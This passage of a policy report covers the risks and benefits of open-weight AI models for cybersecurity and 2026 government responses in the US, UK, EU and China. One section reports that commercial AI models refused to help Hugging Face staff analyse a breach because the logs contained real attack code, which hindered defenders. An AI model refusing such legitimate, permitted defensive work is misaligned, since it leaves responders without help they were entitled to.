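AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says open weights make AI more transparent, let more people test models for faults and reduce market concentration. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that they have professional uses, including analysing sensitive data and authorised security testing.

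Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 breach shows how much this can matter in an emergency. According to Commey, its staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the requests contained real attack code. They then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own servers, which kept the evidence inside the company.

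This case shows that strict filters can hinder people investigating attacks, who would need an exemption if every host had to block attack code. Commey suggests emergency access for identified responders, or a vetted model that they run privately. The second option needn't involve publishing the weights. One case doesn't show how often commercial models refuse such work, or whether another model would have done as well.

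### Preparing defenders and clarifying police powers

Open-weight models have trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, which gives defenders an unplanned defender-first window. With Commey's baseline rates, a typical defender has a 50% chance of deploying protection before attackers find a substitute in a four-month window, and a 63% chance in a seven-month one. The rates are assumptions, but they show why months of warning aren't enough if organisations are slow to install fixes.

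In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives and checks reports of software flaws found with AI, then sends the most important to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. It had already begun sorting reports, but the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws. Commey recommends judging such efforts by tested fixes and protected systems. This work helps regardless of which country the next open-weight model comes from or how large the attacker's token budget is.

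RUSI wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models, and wants the police to build relationships and expertise, before serious criminals use these models routinely. The provider of a closed model can search its own records for a suspect. With an open-weight model, the evidence may be with one of many hosts, with the firm that rents chips to that host, or only on the suspect's computer. Clearer powers would help police find this evidence only if someone kept it.

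Any new powers would also need limits. Privacy International's *Artifical Intelligence Agencies* finds that Britain's Investigatory Powers Act already leaves serious gaps in the protection of rights. Its criticism concerns intelligence agencies' use of AI, but it is also a reason to be careful about extending the Act to requests that people send to a model.

### Government action in 2026

**United States.** In June, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to its closed model Fable 5, according to RUSI. Suspending access would not work for downloaded weights. Also in June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

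The voluntary testing framework that followed in August left out American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news report based on American media accounts, adds that the framework could cover them later if their capabilities jump. The White House didn't intend to publish the details and still hadn't by mid-October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Outsiders therefore can't check what token budgets the tests use.

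Later in August, the White House listed 15 technologies critical to national security, but open-weight AI was not among them (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). In September, the White House announced another executive order and an agreement with industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president stressed working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

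Critics want the testing to go further. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers who publish their models' weights should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Anthropic has proposed mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models and tighter controls on chip exports. Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's security concerns credible, but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

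**United Kingdom.** Parliament has been debating AI as part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In an August amendment listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), Baroness Kidron asks whether the bill's definition of digital services covers large language models and chatbots. In September, ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026).

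The government proposed a broader clause in October. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company or data centre used an open-weight model, the model's developer could fall within the bill's scope as a critical supplier. Coverage would then depend on who relies on the model rather than on how much compute was used to train or run it. Smith criticises the lack of scrutiny and warns that regulation could delay British access to new models.

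Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in mid-November, AISI still had no legal power to make companies share their models. AISI can test an open-weight model without permission once it is published, but it can test one earlier only if the developer chooses to share it.

**European Union and China.** The EU's rules still start from training compute, and *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* found significant gaps in how the AI Act and its code of practice deal with cyber risks from open-weight models. Companies that offer AI services to the public in China must meet rules on content, data and security, but Commey notes that those rules can't recall weights from abroad. China also promotes open-source AI internationally, and the chair's statement from its World AI Conference in July 2026 endorsed responsible international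 cooperation on it.
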